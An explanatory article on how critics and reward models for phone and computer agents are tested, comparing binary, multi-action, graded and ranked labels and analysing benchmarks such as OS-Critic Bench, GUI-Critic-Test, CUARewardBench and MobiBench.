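# Graded and ranked annotation for testing AI critics and reward models

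## What critics and reward models do, and how they are tested

A critic is an AI model that scores or judges an action or answer proposed by another model, called the policy. The actions or answers the policy proposes for the same decision are called candidates. A critic is called a reward model when developers use its scores to select outputs or train the policy. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a critic is often called a judge. Critics score chatbot answers, steps of mathematical reasoning, and the taps and keystrokes of agents that operate phones and computers.

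Developers add critics because policies are inconsistent. A policy built on a language model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so on the same screen it may tap the right button on one try and the wrong one on the next. In a twenty-step task, a single wrong tap can ruin the remaining steps. A critic can check every step without any change to the policy. But the critic can be wrong too, and its mistakes can lead to wrong actions, so researchers also test critics separately from policies.

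### One step of a phone agent

*Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction "Buy a solid black sweater" to introduce a scheme for grading every action on a screen. Suppose the agent has reached the sweater's product page. Its policy takes the instruction, a screenshot and a record of the steps so far, and produces an action. Each action has an action type (tap, type, scroll, open an app) and whatever that type requires, such as a point on the screen or a string of text. The available actions include tapping Buy Now, Add to Cart, the cart icon and Back.

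An agent without a critic carries out the policy's first choice at each step. When there is a critic, the policy samples N candidate actions for the same screen. The critic gives each candidate a separate numerical score based on the instruction, the history and the screenshot. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score, then repeats the process on the new screen.

In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run this loop on recorded and live phone tasks. At each step they take the policy's greedy action (its output with randomness set to zero) and eight random samples. Taps that land in the same cell of a 100 by 100 grid over the screen count as one candidate. They draw each remaining tap as a red circle on its own copy of the screenshot, because coordinates alone don't show which button is there. A separate model, the critic, then gives the probability that each candidate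 is the right action. Scrolls, typed text and decisions to stop get the same kind of score, so the agent can compare them with taps. In one recorded step, a majority vote among the samples would have tapped "Moon Phase Alert", while the critic's scores led to "Settings".

A policy usually assigns a confidence to each of its candidates. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) therefore uses the policy's most confident candidate as the baseline, and every critic reranks the same fixed set. A critic helps only on the steps where its reranking replaces the baseline choice with a better one.

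### Three uses of a score

A critic can veto a single proposed action, choose among several, or supply the reward in training. A score that is good enough for one of these jobs may be useless for another.

The simplest use of a critic is to veto a proposed action. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a phone agent to rename an audio recording. At the fifth step, the agent proposes to tap the delete button. Before the agent acts, the critic returns a correctness score between 0 and 1, a written reason and a suggested replacement. This check is especially useful for deletions and payments, which a later step may be unable to undo. In *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the agent proposes a new action after each rejection, with a limit of three attempts. The critic in *VisCritic* (2026) compares the screens before and after an action,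 and a low score can make the agent retry or backtrack. Checking afterwards gives the critic more evidence, but the agent may already have deleted the recording.

A critic used to veto actions needs a score threshold that works across screens. It has no other candidate to compare the action with, so if it scores everything 0.3 too high, it will let the delete button through, even if it would have scored the correct button higher. Differences between scores above the threshold don't affect the decision, so Buy Now at 0.95 and Add to Cart at 0.8 both pass. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does, since a wrong rejection wastes an attempt and a wrong approval may lose a file.

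Best-of-N selection samples N candidates from the policy and uses the one the critic scores highest, so it needs no threshold. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that any strictly increasing change to the scores, such as doubling them all or adding ten to each, leaves the outcome the same. The critic only has to score the right candidate highest.

This is harder than it looks because the candidates change from step to step. If the policy has sampled Buy Now, the ideal action, the critic only has to rank it first, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. If the samples are Add to Cart, the cart icon and Back, the critic has to rank Add to Cart first, and a critic that has learned only to recognise the ideal action may have little basis for doing so. A critic also cannot select an action that the policy did not propose.

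Some systems combine the veto with selection. Fan and colleagues keep the greedy action unless it scores below a threshold and another candidate outscores it by a set margin, because overriding a correct action makes the step fail. Their rule therefore needs meaningful absolute scores and meaningful gaps between scores, as well as the right candidate ranked first.

The most demanding use of critics and reward models is to provide the reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with high predicted reward more likely. Screen agents can learn in a similar way from a score on every action. The critic prompt in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) separates whether the action had its intended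 immediate effect from whether that effect served the current subgoal. A tap on the cart icon would score well on the first, because the cart opens, but badly on the second if the subgoal doesn't require opening the cart.

Training uses whatever the policy produces, good and bad, so the critic needs to rank outputs sensibly across the whole range of quality. The gaps between its scores also matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Their proof relies on reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of this variance to the power of −1/3, so training is slow when the variance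 is very small.

In an invented example, one reward model gives Buy Now, Add to Cart, the cart icon and Back rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −1, while another gives them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and −1. Both models rank the four actions correctly, but nearly all of the second model's range separates Back from the other three. If a policy never taps Back and chooses equally often among the others, the reward variance is 1,600 times smaller under the second model. The theoretical minimum training time is then about twelve times longer, other things being equal.

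### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

Critics also differ in how many candidates they evaluate at once. A pointwise critic, such as Fan and colleagues', scores each candidate separately. A pairwise critic compares two candidates and picks the better one. A listwise critic scores or ranks the whole set together.

Wu and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for screen agents because a pairwise critic has to prefer one of two actions even when neither is useful. For example, neither the cart icon nor Back would buy the sweater, but the critic must still pick one. This is a defect when the critic is used to veto actions, but it matters less for ranking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pairwise models when relative quality matters more than an absolute score.

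Scoring methods also differ in how many model calls they need. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of candidates for pointwise scoring and with its square for pairwise comparison, while listwise scoring needs only one call. Nine distinct candidates would take nine calls with pointwise scoring, 36 with pairwise comparison (one for each pair) and one with listwise scoring.

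*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a listwise critic for phone agents. All candidate actions go into one prompt, in shuffled order, and each receives a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. A candidate's score therefore depends on the other candidates. "Add to Cart" should score high beside "Back" and low beside "Buy Now", so no fixed threshold could tell whether it is worth doing. A critic can also choose an action without scoring any. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model picks one of the sampled actions.

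A reward model can be trained on one format and used in another. *PaTaRM* (2025) notes that a common type learns from pairs but then scores one answer at a time. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score for a given prompt would fit the data equally well. The training data therefore determine the gaps between scores but not the zero point. This is harmless in best-of-N selection, which only compares scores, but awkward for a veto, which needs a cutoff. Whether learning from pairs produces better critics in general is unsettled, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites experiments on both sides.

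### Kinds of label

To test a critic, researchers need decisions for which they already have some record of what is right. They can make this record in several ways, and the sweater page shows how much information each one captures.

| Kind of label | Buy Now | Add to Cart | Cart icon | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, one sampled action labelled | no label | correct | no label | no label |
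| Binary, one recorded action counted as correct | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Multi-action | valid | valid | not valid | not valid |
| Graded | optimal | suboptimal | distractor | unrelated error |
| Ranked | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |

A binary label marks an action as correct or wrong. It is usually used in single-label tests, where each decision has only one labelled candidate, or only one candidate counted as correct. Wu and colleagues built the first kind by sampling one action per screenshot and having human experts mark whether it advanced the task. If the sampled action on the sweater page were Add to Cart, the test would label that button correct and leave the other three unlabelled. The second kind treats the demonstrator's action in a recorded run as the answer. If the demonstrator tapped Buy Now, Add to Cart and Back would be counted as equally wrong. Wanyan and colleagues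 took correct actions from recorded runs and used rules to pick out incorrect ones. They acknowledge that such rules can penalise correct actions. They filtered the data with a second model and had people annotate the test set.

Multi-action annotation marks every valid action at a step but does not rank them. For example, Buy Now and Add to Cart are both marked valid, and the quicker route is not labelled as better.

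Graded annotation assigns each candidate to one of several ordered quality levels. Sun and colleagues use four levels. In a shopping task, for example, Buy Now is optimal. Add to Cart is suboptimal because it advances the task but wastes steps. The cart icon is a distractor because it looks related to the instruction but does not advance the task. Back is an unrelated error.

Ranked labels give only the order of the candidate actions. The order may be complete, as in the table, or it may only place one preferred action above several rejected ones. A ranking of four useless actions looks the same as a ranking of four good ones, whereas grades would distinguish them. Grades also allow ties, which helps on a crowded screen, where it would be pointless to have annotators rank twenty irrelevant buttons. A ranked test checks whether the critic correctly orders several candidates for the same decision.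 Researchers can still run one with graded labels by leaving out pairs that have the same grade.

### Comparing scores with labels

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the critic's output agrees with the label, but the definition of a case depends on the test. With binary labels, the researcher turns each score into a yes or no and counts the matches. In a selection test, a case is a whole decision, and the critic is right if it ranks the labelled candidate first. With graded or ranked labels, a case is often a pair of candidates, and the critic is right if it scores the better one higher. Sun and colleagues compute pairwise preference accuracy this way, using pairs from two neighbouring grades and counting a tie as half correct.

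An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score a critic would get by ordering candidates at random. Chance is 50% for pairs, 25% for picking the one correct action out of four, and 1 in 24, or about 4%, for putting all four in the right order. An accuracy of 60% is weak on pairs but strong on a choice among four. Accuracy can also mislead on yes-or-no tests. If nine actions in ten are wrong, a critic that rejects everything is 90% accurate. Wu and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of approved actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the critic approves. A critic that rejects everything has an F1 score of zero.

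The same set of scores can give different results depending on the label and the measure. Suppose a critic scores Buy Now 0.9, the cart icon 0.6, Add to Cart 0.4 and Back 0.1, and approves any action scoring 0.5 or above. Its yes-or-no accuracy is 75% if the demonstrator's tap on Buy Now is the only correct action, since its one mistake is approving the cart icon. Accuracy falls to 50% with multi-action labels, because the critic also wrongly rejects Add to Cart. It orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, or 83%. When used to select an action, it correctly picks Buy Now, but if the policy doesn't sample Buy Now, it picks the cart icon and the agent opens the cart.

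## What a test with one label per decision cannot show

Two critics can both get full marks on a single-label test even if they would lead an agent to take different actions. In an invented example, two critics score actions on the sweater page, and each approves any action with a score of 0.5 or above.

| Critic | Buy Now | Add to Cart | Cart icon | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
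| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the test builders sample one action per screen and happen to draw only clear cases, Buy Now on some screens and Back on others. Both critics approve Buy Now and reject Back, so both score 100%. The test contains neither of the two actions they disagree about, Add to Cart (suboptimal) and the cart icon (a distractor).

The disagreement does no harm while the policy keeps proposing Buy Now, because both critics rank it first. But if the policy proposes Buy Now only 30% of the time and the agent draws four samples, all four miss it in about 24% of steps (0.7^4). Critic A then picks Add to Cart if the samples include it, and the agent moves towards the purchase. Critic B prefers the cart icon, and the agent opens a cart with no sweater in it.

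How often the two critics choose differently depends on which other actions the policy proposes. Suppose it proposes Add to Cart 30% of the time, the cart icon 25% and Back 15%. Four samples would then include both Add to Cart and the cart icon, but not Buy Now, in 17% of steps. Over ten steps with these same rates, the critics would choose differently at least once in 85% of runs.

The 24% figure assumes that the policy is equally reliable on every screen, which is optimistic. If the policy finds the best action 50% of the time on half the screens and 10% of the time on the other half, its average is still 30%, but four samples miss the best action in 36% of steps. Extra samples help less too. Eight samples would miss it in 6% of steps with the even policy but 22% with the uneven one, because each sample still has only a 10% chance of finding the best action on the harder screens.

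A test that counts only the demonstrator's tap on Buy Now as correct can't separate critics A and B, even if it labels all four buttons. Both score 75%, because critic A loses a mark for approving Add to Cart, a valid alternative, and critic B loses one for approving the cart icon. A third critic that gave both of those buttons 0.2 would score 100%, even though its scores don't distinguish the button that helps from the one that doesn't. Multi-action labels would separate critics A and B, giving A 100% and B 50%.

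### Three blind spots

A single-label test leaves three orderings unchecked, even when the score is perfect. The table shows how often each ordering determines the agent's action, for the same invented policy and four samples per step.

| Ordering | When it decides the action | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Among acceptable actions: Buy Now above Add to Cart | The samples include both | 55% |
| Suboptimal against distractor: Add to Cart above the cart icon | The samples include both, but not Buy Now | 17% |
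| Among wrong actions: the cart icon above Back | The samples include both and nothing better | 2% |

The order among acceptable actions comes up most often here, because the policy frequently proposes more than one workable route. A critic that gave Add to Cart 0.95 and Buy Now 0.9 would pass any yes-or-no test and still choose the longer route whenever the samples included both. Longer routes also have more chances to fail. If the policy gets each step right 95% of the time, three extra steps cut the chance of a faultless run by about 14%. Wanyan and colleagues give shorter routes as one of their reasons for adding a critic. In one of their examples, the critic rejects a slow way of switching on Bluetooth and suggests the control centre instead.

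The order among wrong actions rarely affects the agent's choice in this example, but a mistake in that order can do the most harm. Suppose the task is to rename a recording, and a critic scores tapping the delete button 0.2 and opening the wrong menu 0.1. The critic correctly rejects both actions, but if they are the only two candidates in best-of-N selection, the agent deletes the recording. A veto on scores below the threshold would prevent this. In training, where every sampled action counts, the order matters more than 2% of the time.

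The boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors separates actions that help from actions that only look helpful. Add to Cart and the cart icon both relate to shopping and share the word "cart", so a critic that mostly matches screen text to the instruction could easily confuse them. *Beyond Binary* found that real critics also give overlapping scores to suboptimal actions and distractors.

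### Where binary labels are enough

The two-critic example shows only that such a pair of critics can exist. If critics that handle the clear cases well usually handle the middle cases well too, a single-label score would still be a reasonable substitute. The boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors also matters less when the policy is good. If a policy proposes the best action 90% of the time on every screen, all four samples would miss it in only one step in 10,000, so the boundary would hardly ever affect the policy's choices.

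Binary labels can also test the boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors, if the test includes both kinds and reports them separately. Suppose a test has 45 optimal actions, 45 irrelevant ones, five suboptimal ones and five distractors, and its labels count the optimal and suboptimal actions as correct. Critic A scores 100%. Critic B gets every suboptimal action and distractor wrong but still scores 90%, so the difference in quality looks modest. Separate figures would show that critic B scored 0% on both kinds. But reporting them requires someone to record which correct actions are suboptimal and which wrong ones are distractors, which is most of the work of grading the actions.

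Even separate figures only show whether each score falls above or below the threshold. A critic that scores Add to Cart 0.8 and the cart icon 0.6 approves both, so it fails on the cart icon, which is the distractor, but it would still pick Add to Cart over the icon in best-of-N selection. Researchers can check this ordering with binary labels if they label several candidates on the same screen, keep the critic's raw scores, and count how often a valid action outscores an invalid one. Binary labels cannot show whether the critic correctly orders two valid actions or two invalid ones.

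A critic used only as a veto doesn't need a full ranking, because it judges one action at a time. The boundary between blocked and allowed actions still matters, since critic B would block Add to Cart but let the agent open the cart.

Developers also have to decide whether a veto should stop suboptimal actions at all. With the invented policy, rejecting Add to Cart and drawing again produces Buy Now 30% of the time, Add to Cart again 30% of the time and a useless action 40% of the time. Accepting Add to Cart may well be better. A stronger policy would make rejection more attractive, so the right label for Add to Cart in a veto test depends partly on which policy the critic will supervise.

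### How tests for screen agents treat the middle ground

OS-Critic Bench, by Wu and colleagues, separates correct actions from wrong ones by whether they contribute to the task. The test has 738 cases: 438 from phones, 152 from desktop computers and 148 from the web. Half the actions are correct and half are wrong. For each proposed action, the critic answers the question "Does this action contribute to the completion of the task?" The answer should be yes for Add to Cart and no for the cart icon, so the test can include both kinds of action. But a detour gets the same yes as the quickest route, and the test has no second action on the same screen to compare it with.

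Wu and colleagues object to pairwise judging because it forces a choice between two useless actions. That objection doesn't rule out finer labels, since graded annotation can give both actions the same grade. Their design does preserve the absolute meaning of a yes, which a veto needs.

The results show how much a single accuracy figure can hide. In Wu and colleagues' late-2025 comparison, GPT-5, their own critic OS-Oracle-7B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all get between 494 and 503 of the 738 cases right. That spread is too small to rank them. Because the test has equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, the accuracy and F1 scores together are enough to work out what the top two got wrong:

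| Critic | Cases right | Correct actions approved | Wrong actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 503 of 738 | 249 of 369 | 115 of 369 |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 502 of 738 | 316 of 369 | 183 of 369 |

Used to veto an agent's actions, OS-Oracle-7B would interrupt the agent less often than GPT-5 but let through about half of the wrong actions, compared with about a third for GPT-5. Binary labels are enough to measure this difference, but not to tell how many of OS-Oracle-7B's 183 mistaken approvals were tempting distractors and how many were plainly irrelevant. That breakdown would matter to anyone using the model to choose among samples.

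Whether an action is redundant can depend on a small detail of the screen. Wu and colleagues make wrong examples for training by repeating clicks that have already worked and adding scrolls at the end of a page. In one of their case studies, an agent renaming an image presses Ctrl+A to select the old file name. OS-Oracle-7B accepts the action, but GPT-4o rejects it on the grounds that the text is already selected, a claim Wu and colleagues attribute to hallucination. If the text had already been highlighted in the screenshot, the keystroke would have been redundant.

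GUI-Critic-Test, built by Wanyan and colleagues, has 656 cases with new phone instructions, 114 from phone apps missing from the training data, and 418 from the web. The way they built it tends to exclude borderline actions. For the wrong actions, they used a model's proposals on the recorded screens that broke their rules. Before people annotated the test, they discarded every action on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label.

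Suppose the demonstrator tapped Buy Now and the model proposed Add to Cart. The rules would probably mark Add to Cart as wrong. If GPT-4o judged it helpful, the case would be dropped because the two labels disagreed. If GPT-4o also marked it as wrong, the case would be kept as an error unless a human annotator corrected it. A suboptimal action could therefore be left out or get the same label as Back.

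The filter kept only the labels GPT-4o agreed with, so GPT-4o should score close to 100% on the finished test, but it scores between 62% and 68% on the three parts. Either the annotators changed many labels, or GPT-4o's judgements vary a good deal from one prompt to the next. If its judgements vary that much, the filter removed some cases by chance, as well as some because they were contestable.

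The test sets are also small. On the 114 cases from unfamiliar apps, Wanyan and colleagues' trained critic scores 58.8% and the untrained model it started from scores 57.0%, a difference of two cases. On the 656 cases with new instructions, training raises accuracy from 54.9% to 69.2%, a gain much less likely to be due to chance.

GUI-Critic-Test cannot show whether a critic leads to shorter routes, because it has no label for a slow but workable action. To find out, Wanyan and colleagues had to run the agent on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated phone. Among the tasks on which the agent got the same result with and without the critic, it took fewer steps with the critic on 31.8%.

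*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test built on desktop tasks, defines a correct step as one that raises the probability of completing the task, an incorrect step as one that lowers it, and a redundant step as one that leaves it unchanged. The test largely leaves out redundant steps because its Youtu-Agent team found them much less harmful than incorrect steps and considerably harder to identify reliably.

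This definition measures only the chance of success, not the number of steps, so it is hard to apply to suboptimal actions. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of buying the sweater before it acts, 95% after Buy Now and 91% after Add to Cart. Add to Cart is a correct step by this definition, but no annotator could reliably tell 91% from 90%. In practice it would look redundant, and the test would probably omit it.

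The remaining steps are still difficult because *CUARewardBench* labels only "key" actions, 182 good and 164 bad. A key good action helps a lot but isn't obvious, while a key bad action does serious damage but looks reasonable. The benchmark therefore tests deceptive mistakes thoroughly. However, a critic doesn't have to choose between a deceptive mistake and a clumsy but useful action, because each label describes only the action the agent took.

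Critics make many errors even without the redundant steps. The best single model in the study, GLM-4.5V, judges 67.9% of the steps correctly, compared with 52.6% for approving every step. The team also combined three judgements, one from Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two from GLM-4.5V with different prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. About 82% of the approvals and 85% of the rejections were then correct, but the published rates imply that the three agreed on only 156 of the 346 steps. An agent that used this combination as a veto would need a fallback for more than half of its steps, and the benchmark figures don't measure how good that fallback is.

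A critic can penalise redundant steps even when the labels ignore them. For judging whole runs, the team compared a prompt about task success alone with one that also covered redundant steps, the first error and better alternatives. The longer prompt raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's approvals that were correct by 9.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of its rejections that were correct by 4.4 points. The team's explanation is that the extra questions make the model more likely to fail a successful run over minor imperfections. A critic's score therefore depends partly on whether its prompt treats redundant steps the same way the annotators did.

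### Tests with a third label

Researchers had a label for cases between good and bad before they began testing critics for screen agents. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on steps in a model's mathematical solutions. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could mark it neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance because it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, or subtly misleading.

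The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat such steps until test time, when they chose to count neutral as positive. Their reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and they checked whether the highest-scoring solution had the right final answer. If the model gives a step a 60% chance of being positive, 30% of being neutral and 10% of being negative, the step scores 0.9 when neutral counts as positive and 0.6 when it counts as negative. A solution with five such steps scores 0.59 or 0.08. Counting neutral as positive means that a pointless but valid step lowers the score no more than a useful one. That suits a search for correct answers, but it doesn't test whether the model can tell the two kinds of step apart.

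In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the Action Judge benchmark from 3,000 agent decisions, split equally among web search, terminal work and writing software. The benchmark keeps three labels in the test itself. A critical decision closes an important gap or makes a necessary change. An exploratory decision reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea. A noisy decision repeats earlier work, breaks a constraint or leads in an unproductive direction.

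Exploring may be the best thing an agent can do when it lacks information, so an exploratory decision isn't quite a suboptimal one. But a strict test might count many useful exploratory actions as wrong. In the researchers' annotated data, 43% of terminal decisions are exploratory, more than are critical or noisy. A binary test would have to label each of them right or wrong.

The researchers had each benchmark decision annotated more than once, filtered the results for consistency and had a model review them. For the related training data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each decision three times, and the unanimous cases formed the high-confidence pool. Filtering makes the labels more dependable but removes the decisions that are hardest to classify, so the score measures how well a critic recognises clear examples of exploration.

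The labels also depend on hindsight. In the training data, the annotating model sees the tool's response and the rest of the run, whereas the critic sees only what came before the action. A sensible search that happens to find nothing may therefore get a worse label than it deserved when the agent chose it. The researchers accept this and describe each label as a record of one observed continuation. Labelling this way limits how high any critic can score, since part of the outcome depends on luck.

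The researchers report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Their trained model reaches 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model they tried, reaches 59.9%. In use, their agent carries out both critical and exploratory actions and replaces only noisy ones. Confusing critical with exploratory decisions would therefore lower a model's benchmark score without changing what the agent does. Each decision also has only one labelled action. Three-way labels can show developers where a critic goes wrong, but not which of two exploratory actions it would choose.

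*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the problem of several valid routes. A robot's policy states its immediate intention with every movement, such as gripping a particular object, and the critic judges whether the movement achieved it. The verdict can be achieved, failed, partial (for deliberately incremental movements) or unverifiable (when the camera images aren't enough to tell). For completed actions, the researchers reduce these verdicts to success or failure.

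Judging each action against the agent's stated intention makes the label much easier to assign, but the label then measures only whether the agent did what it intended, not whether the intention was useful. A shopping agent that announced "open the cart" and tapped the cart icon would still succeed, even though opening the cart doesn't advance the purchase. The failure category for wrong choices covers only actions that contradict the stated object, category or order.

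The same study shows why a single label for failure loses information. The robots recovered from 57.7% of their failed actions by the end of the episode, and they recovered less often from misalignments than from bad grips. Half of the successful episodes contained at least one failure. A robot may therefore need only a second attempt at the grip after one failed action but be stuck after another, even though both actions get the same label.

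GPT-6 Astra chose the robots' movements in these episodes and also served as the critic, so Du and colleagues checked its verdicts against human labels for 400 actions. They report that the two align closely, and that the critic becomes much worse at naming the type of failure when it isn't given the stated intention. People labelled 66% of the 400 actions as failures, so a critic that called every action a failure would match the human verdict about two-thirds of the time.

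## MobiBench: marking every valid action at a step

A test that treats the demonstrator's action as the only correct one penalises agents for taking any other action that would work. Im, Jo and colleagues (*Modular and Multi-Path-Aware Offline Benchmarking for Mobile GUI Agents*, 2025) measured how much this lowers phone agents' scores, and built the MobiBench benchmark to avoid it.

MobiBench scores policies, but its labels are also useful for testing critics because they mark every valid action on a screen. These labels are enough to tell critics A and B apart on the sweater page. Im and colleagues also used MobiBench to test what happens when a critic checks an agent's actions.

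### One default path with branches

Annotators could fix single-path labels by recording every valid route, but the number of routes grows very quickly because each extra choice leads to new screens with choices of their own. For the 105 tasks they took from AndroidWorld, Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,533 screens to cover all routes, compared with 991 for MobiBench.

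MobiBench avoids this work by keeping one recorded path per task, the default path, and marking all the valid actions on each of its screens. If the agent proposes any of the marked actions, the step counts as correct and the agent moves to the next screen on the default path, whichever valid action it chose. MobiBench also rewrites the agent's record of past steps as if it had taken the default action.

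Suppose the default path for the sweater task goes through Buy Now and the agent taps Add to Cart. The agent gets credit for the step, but its next step starts on the checkout page with a history showing that it tapped Buy Now, so it never has to open the cart and check out from there. Im and colleagues justify this by arguing that choosing a valid action at every step is effectively the same as following a correct path.

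A task counts as completed only if every step is correct, so one systematic mistake can reduce an agent's score to zero. GUI-OWL 7B, a small model trained for screen control, gets 61% of steps right but completes no tasks. When Im and colleagues leave out the steps that open an app or declare the task finished, it completes 36% of tasks.

### How the annotators found the valid actions

Im and colleagues built the labels in four stages, with 27 annotators who were not experts.

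1. They took tasks and recorded paths from four existing datasets. The original recordings became the default paths, so nobody had to decide which of several routes should be the default.
2. Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed candidate actions for each screen. The prompt asked for every action that could serve the goal, including optional routes.
3. Annotators added actions that the models had missed and deleted wrong or redundant ones. In pilot studies, people had done this more reliably than they had written out whole paths from scratch.
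4. Three annotators checked the labels independently, and an action stayed in the valid set if at least two of them accepted it.

MobiBench covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, with 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 valid actions, an average of 2.95 per step. A task counts as complex if its screens average more than 40 interface elements.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Complex tasks | Elements per screen | Valid actions per step |
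|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaTouch | 163 | 53 | 36.3 | 2.76 |
| MobileGPT | 73 | 30 | 34.6 | 2.85 |
| Meta-GUI | 167 | 112 | 41.5 | 3.38 |
| AndroidWorld | 105 | 16 | 28.2 | 2.38 |
| All | 508 | 211 | 36.5 | 2.95 |

Crowded screens tend to offer more valid actions, but some of the alternatives barely differ. For example, the prompt told the models to also consider tapping a search field wherever typing into it would work, although tapping the field and then typing are two halves of the same step.

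The labels can also miss valid actions. A valid action that neither the models nor the annotators listed counts as wrong, as it would in a single-path test. Because two language models supplied the first list, the labels may be biased towards the routes such models tend to generate.

### How often a single label penalises a valid action

Im and colleagues conclude that the single-path datasets they started from have up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. A step has 2.95 valid actions on average, so if only one counts as correct, the other 1.95, or 66%, are counted as wrong.

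Of the 12,339 valid actions, 8,166 are not the default. A critic test that counted only the default action on each of these screens as correct would therefore mislabel 66% of the valid actions.

Applying the 66% figure to agents means assuming that they are equally likely to choose any valid action. Even then, 66% is an upper limit, because the number of valid actions varies between screens. If half the screens had one valid action and the other half had 4.9, the average would still be 2.95, but a single label would penalise only 40% of valid choices.

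Real agents choose the default action far more often than that. With its best settings, GPT-4.1 completes 42.72% of the 508 tasks under MobiBench's labels and 27.36% when only the default action counts. So about 64% of its successful runs took the default action at every step. If those runs had eight steps each, roughly the average for a task, about 5% of GPT-4.1's valid actions differed from the default. Successful tasks are probably shorter than average, and with five steps the estimate rises to about 9%. If 66% of its valid actions had differed from the default, fewer than one in 5,000 successful eight-step runs would have taken the default action at every step.

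A 5% penalty per step still removes more than a third of GPT-4.1's successes, because one mismatched step fails the whole task. GPT-4.1 mini loses less, with its success rate dropping from 32.68% to 23.03%, so single-path labels shrink the gap between the two models from 10 points to about 4.

Penalising valid actions does more damage when developers use the same labels as a training reward. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem partial verifiability, meaning that several actions may be correct but the data can confirm only the demonstrated one. The training method they study samples a group of actions from the policy for the same screen and compares each action's reward with the group average. Suppose the demonstrator tapped Add to Cart, and the policy samples Buy Now four times and Add to Cart four times. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average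 is 0.5, so training makes Buy Now less likely even though it is the quicker route.

Yang and colleagues reduce the damage by penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point and by giving less weight to negative signals that may be unreliable. They found that, without the penalty, the share of steps matching the demonstrator was a poor predictor of how many live tasks the agent would complete.

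### Checking the scores against human judges

To find out whether multi-action labels give realistic scores, Im and colleagues tested one agent, m3a with GPT-4.1, on the 105 AndroidWorld tasks. They scored it offline with single-path labels and with MobiBench's labels. They also ran it live, where AndroidWorld's code checked whether it had completed each task and three human judges reviewed the full runs. The judges agreed 93% of the time. All the figures are averages over three runs.

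| Share of tasks completed | All 105 | Simple screens (43) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-path labels | 16.18% | 20.93% | 6.5% | 29.16% | 50.15% |
| MobiBench | 33.97% | 41.86% | 21.73% | 47.91% | 94.72% |
| AndroidWorld's live checks | 30.63% | 44.57% | 23.18% | 14.58% | 94.90% |
| Human judges | 32.27% | 46.51% | 24.39% | 17.36% | – |

The agent's success rate measured with single-path labels is half the rate the judges found, while MobiBench's overall rate is within two points of the judges' rate. AndroidWorld's live checks are equally close, but they required 17,458 lines of code for 116 tasks, and live runs take about five times as long as offline ones.

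The 94.72% that Im and colleagues describe as agreement with human evaluators appears to compare overall success rates rather than verdicts on individual tasks. The published numbers fit a calculation that divides the gap between MobiBench's success rate and the judges' rate by the judges' rate, then subtracts the result from one. The gap is 1.70 points, or 5.3% of the judges' 32.27%. A benchmark could score 100% on this measure while passing an entirely different set of tasks from the judges, as long as the totals matched.

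The totals match here partly because errors cancel out. MobiBench passes the agent on about 7.7 of the 16 tasks with complex screens, while the judges pass it on 2.8. But MobiBench passes about two fewer simple tasks and one fewer moderate task than the judges, so its overall total is less than two tasks higher. On the complex tasks alone, the same formula gives a fidelity of −76%.

Im and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the default paths. People tend to record short, direct paths, and MobiBench puts the agent back on the default path after every valid step. In a live run, an agent that picks a slower option has to finish the longer route, which gives it more chances to go wrong.

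This can't be the whole explanation, because single-path labels also overestimate success on complex screens (29.16% against 17.36%), where the agent passes only if it never leaves the default path. Differences between the recorded and live screens may contribute, and so may chance, since there are only 16 complex tasks.

The overestimate matters more for the full benchmark than for the 105 tasks used to check it, because only 15% of those tasks are complex, compared with 42% of all 508. If the agent's success rates at each level of complexity held for the full set, MobiBench would report about 36% and human judges about 25%, a fidelity of 57%. The check included only 16 complex tasks, too few for a reliable forecast, but the 94.72% may not hold for the full benchmark either.

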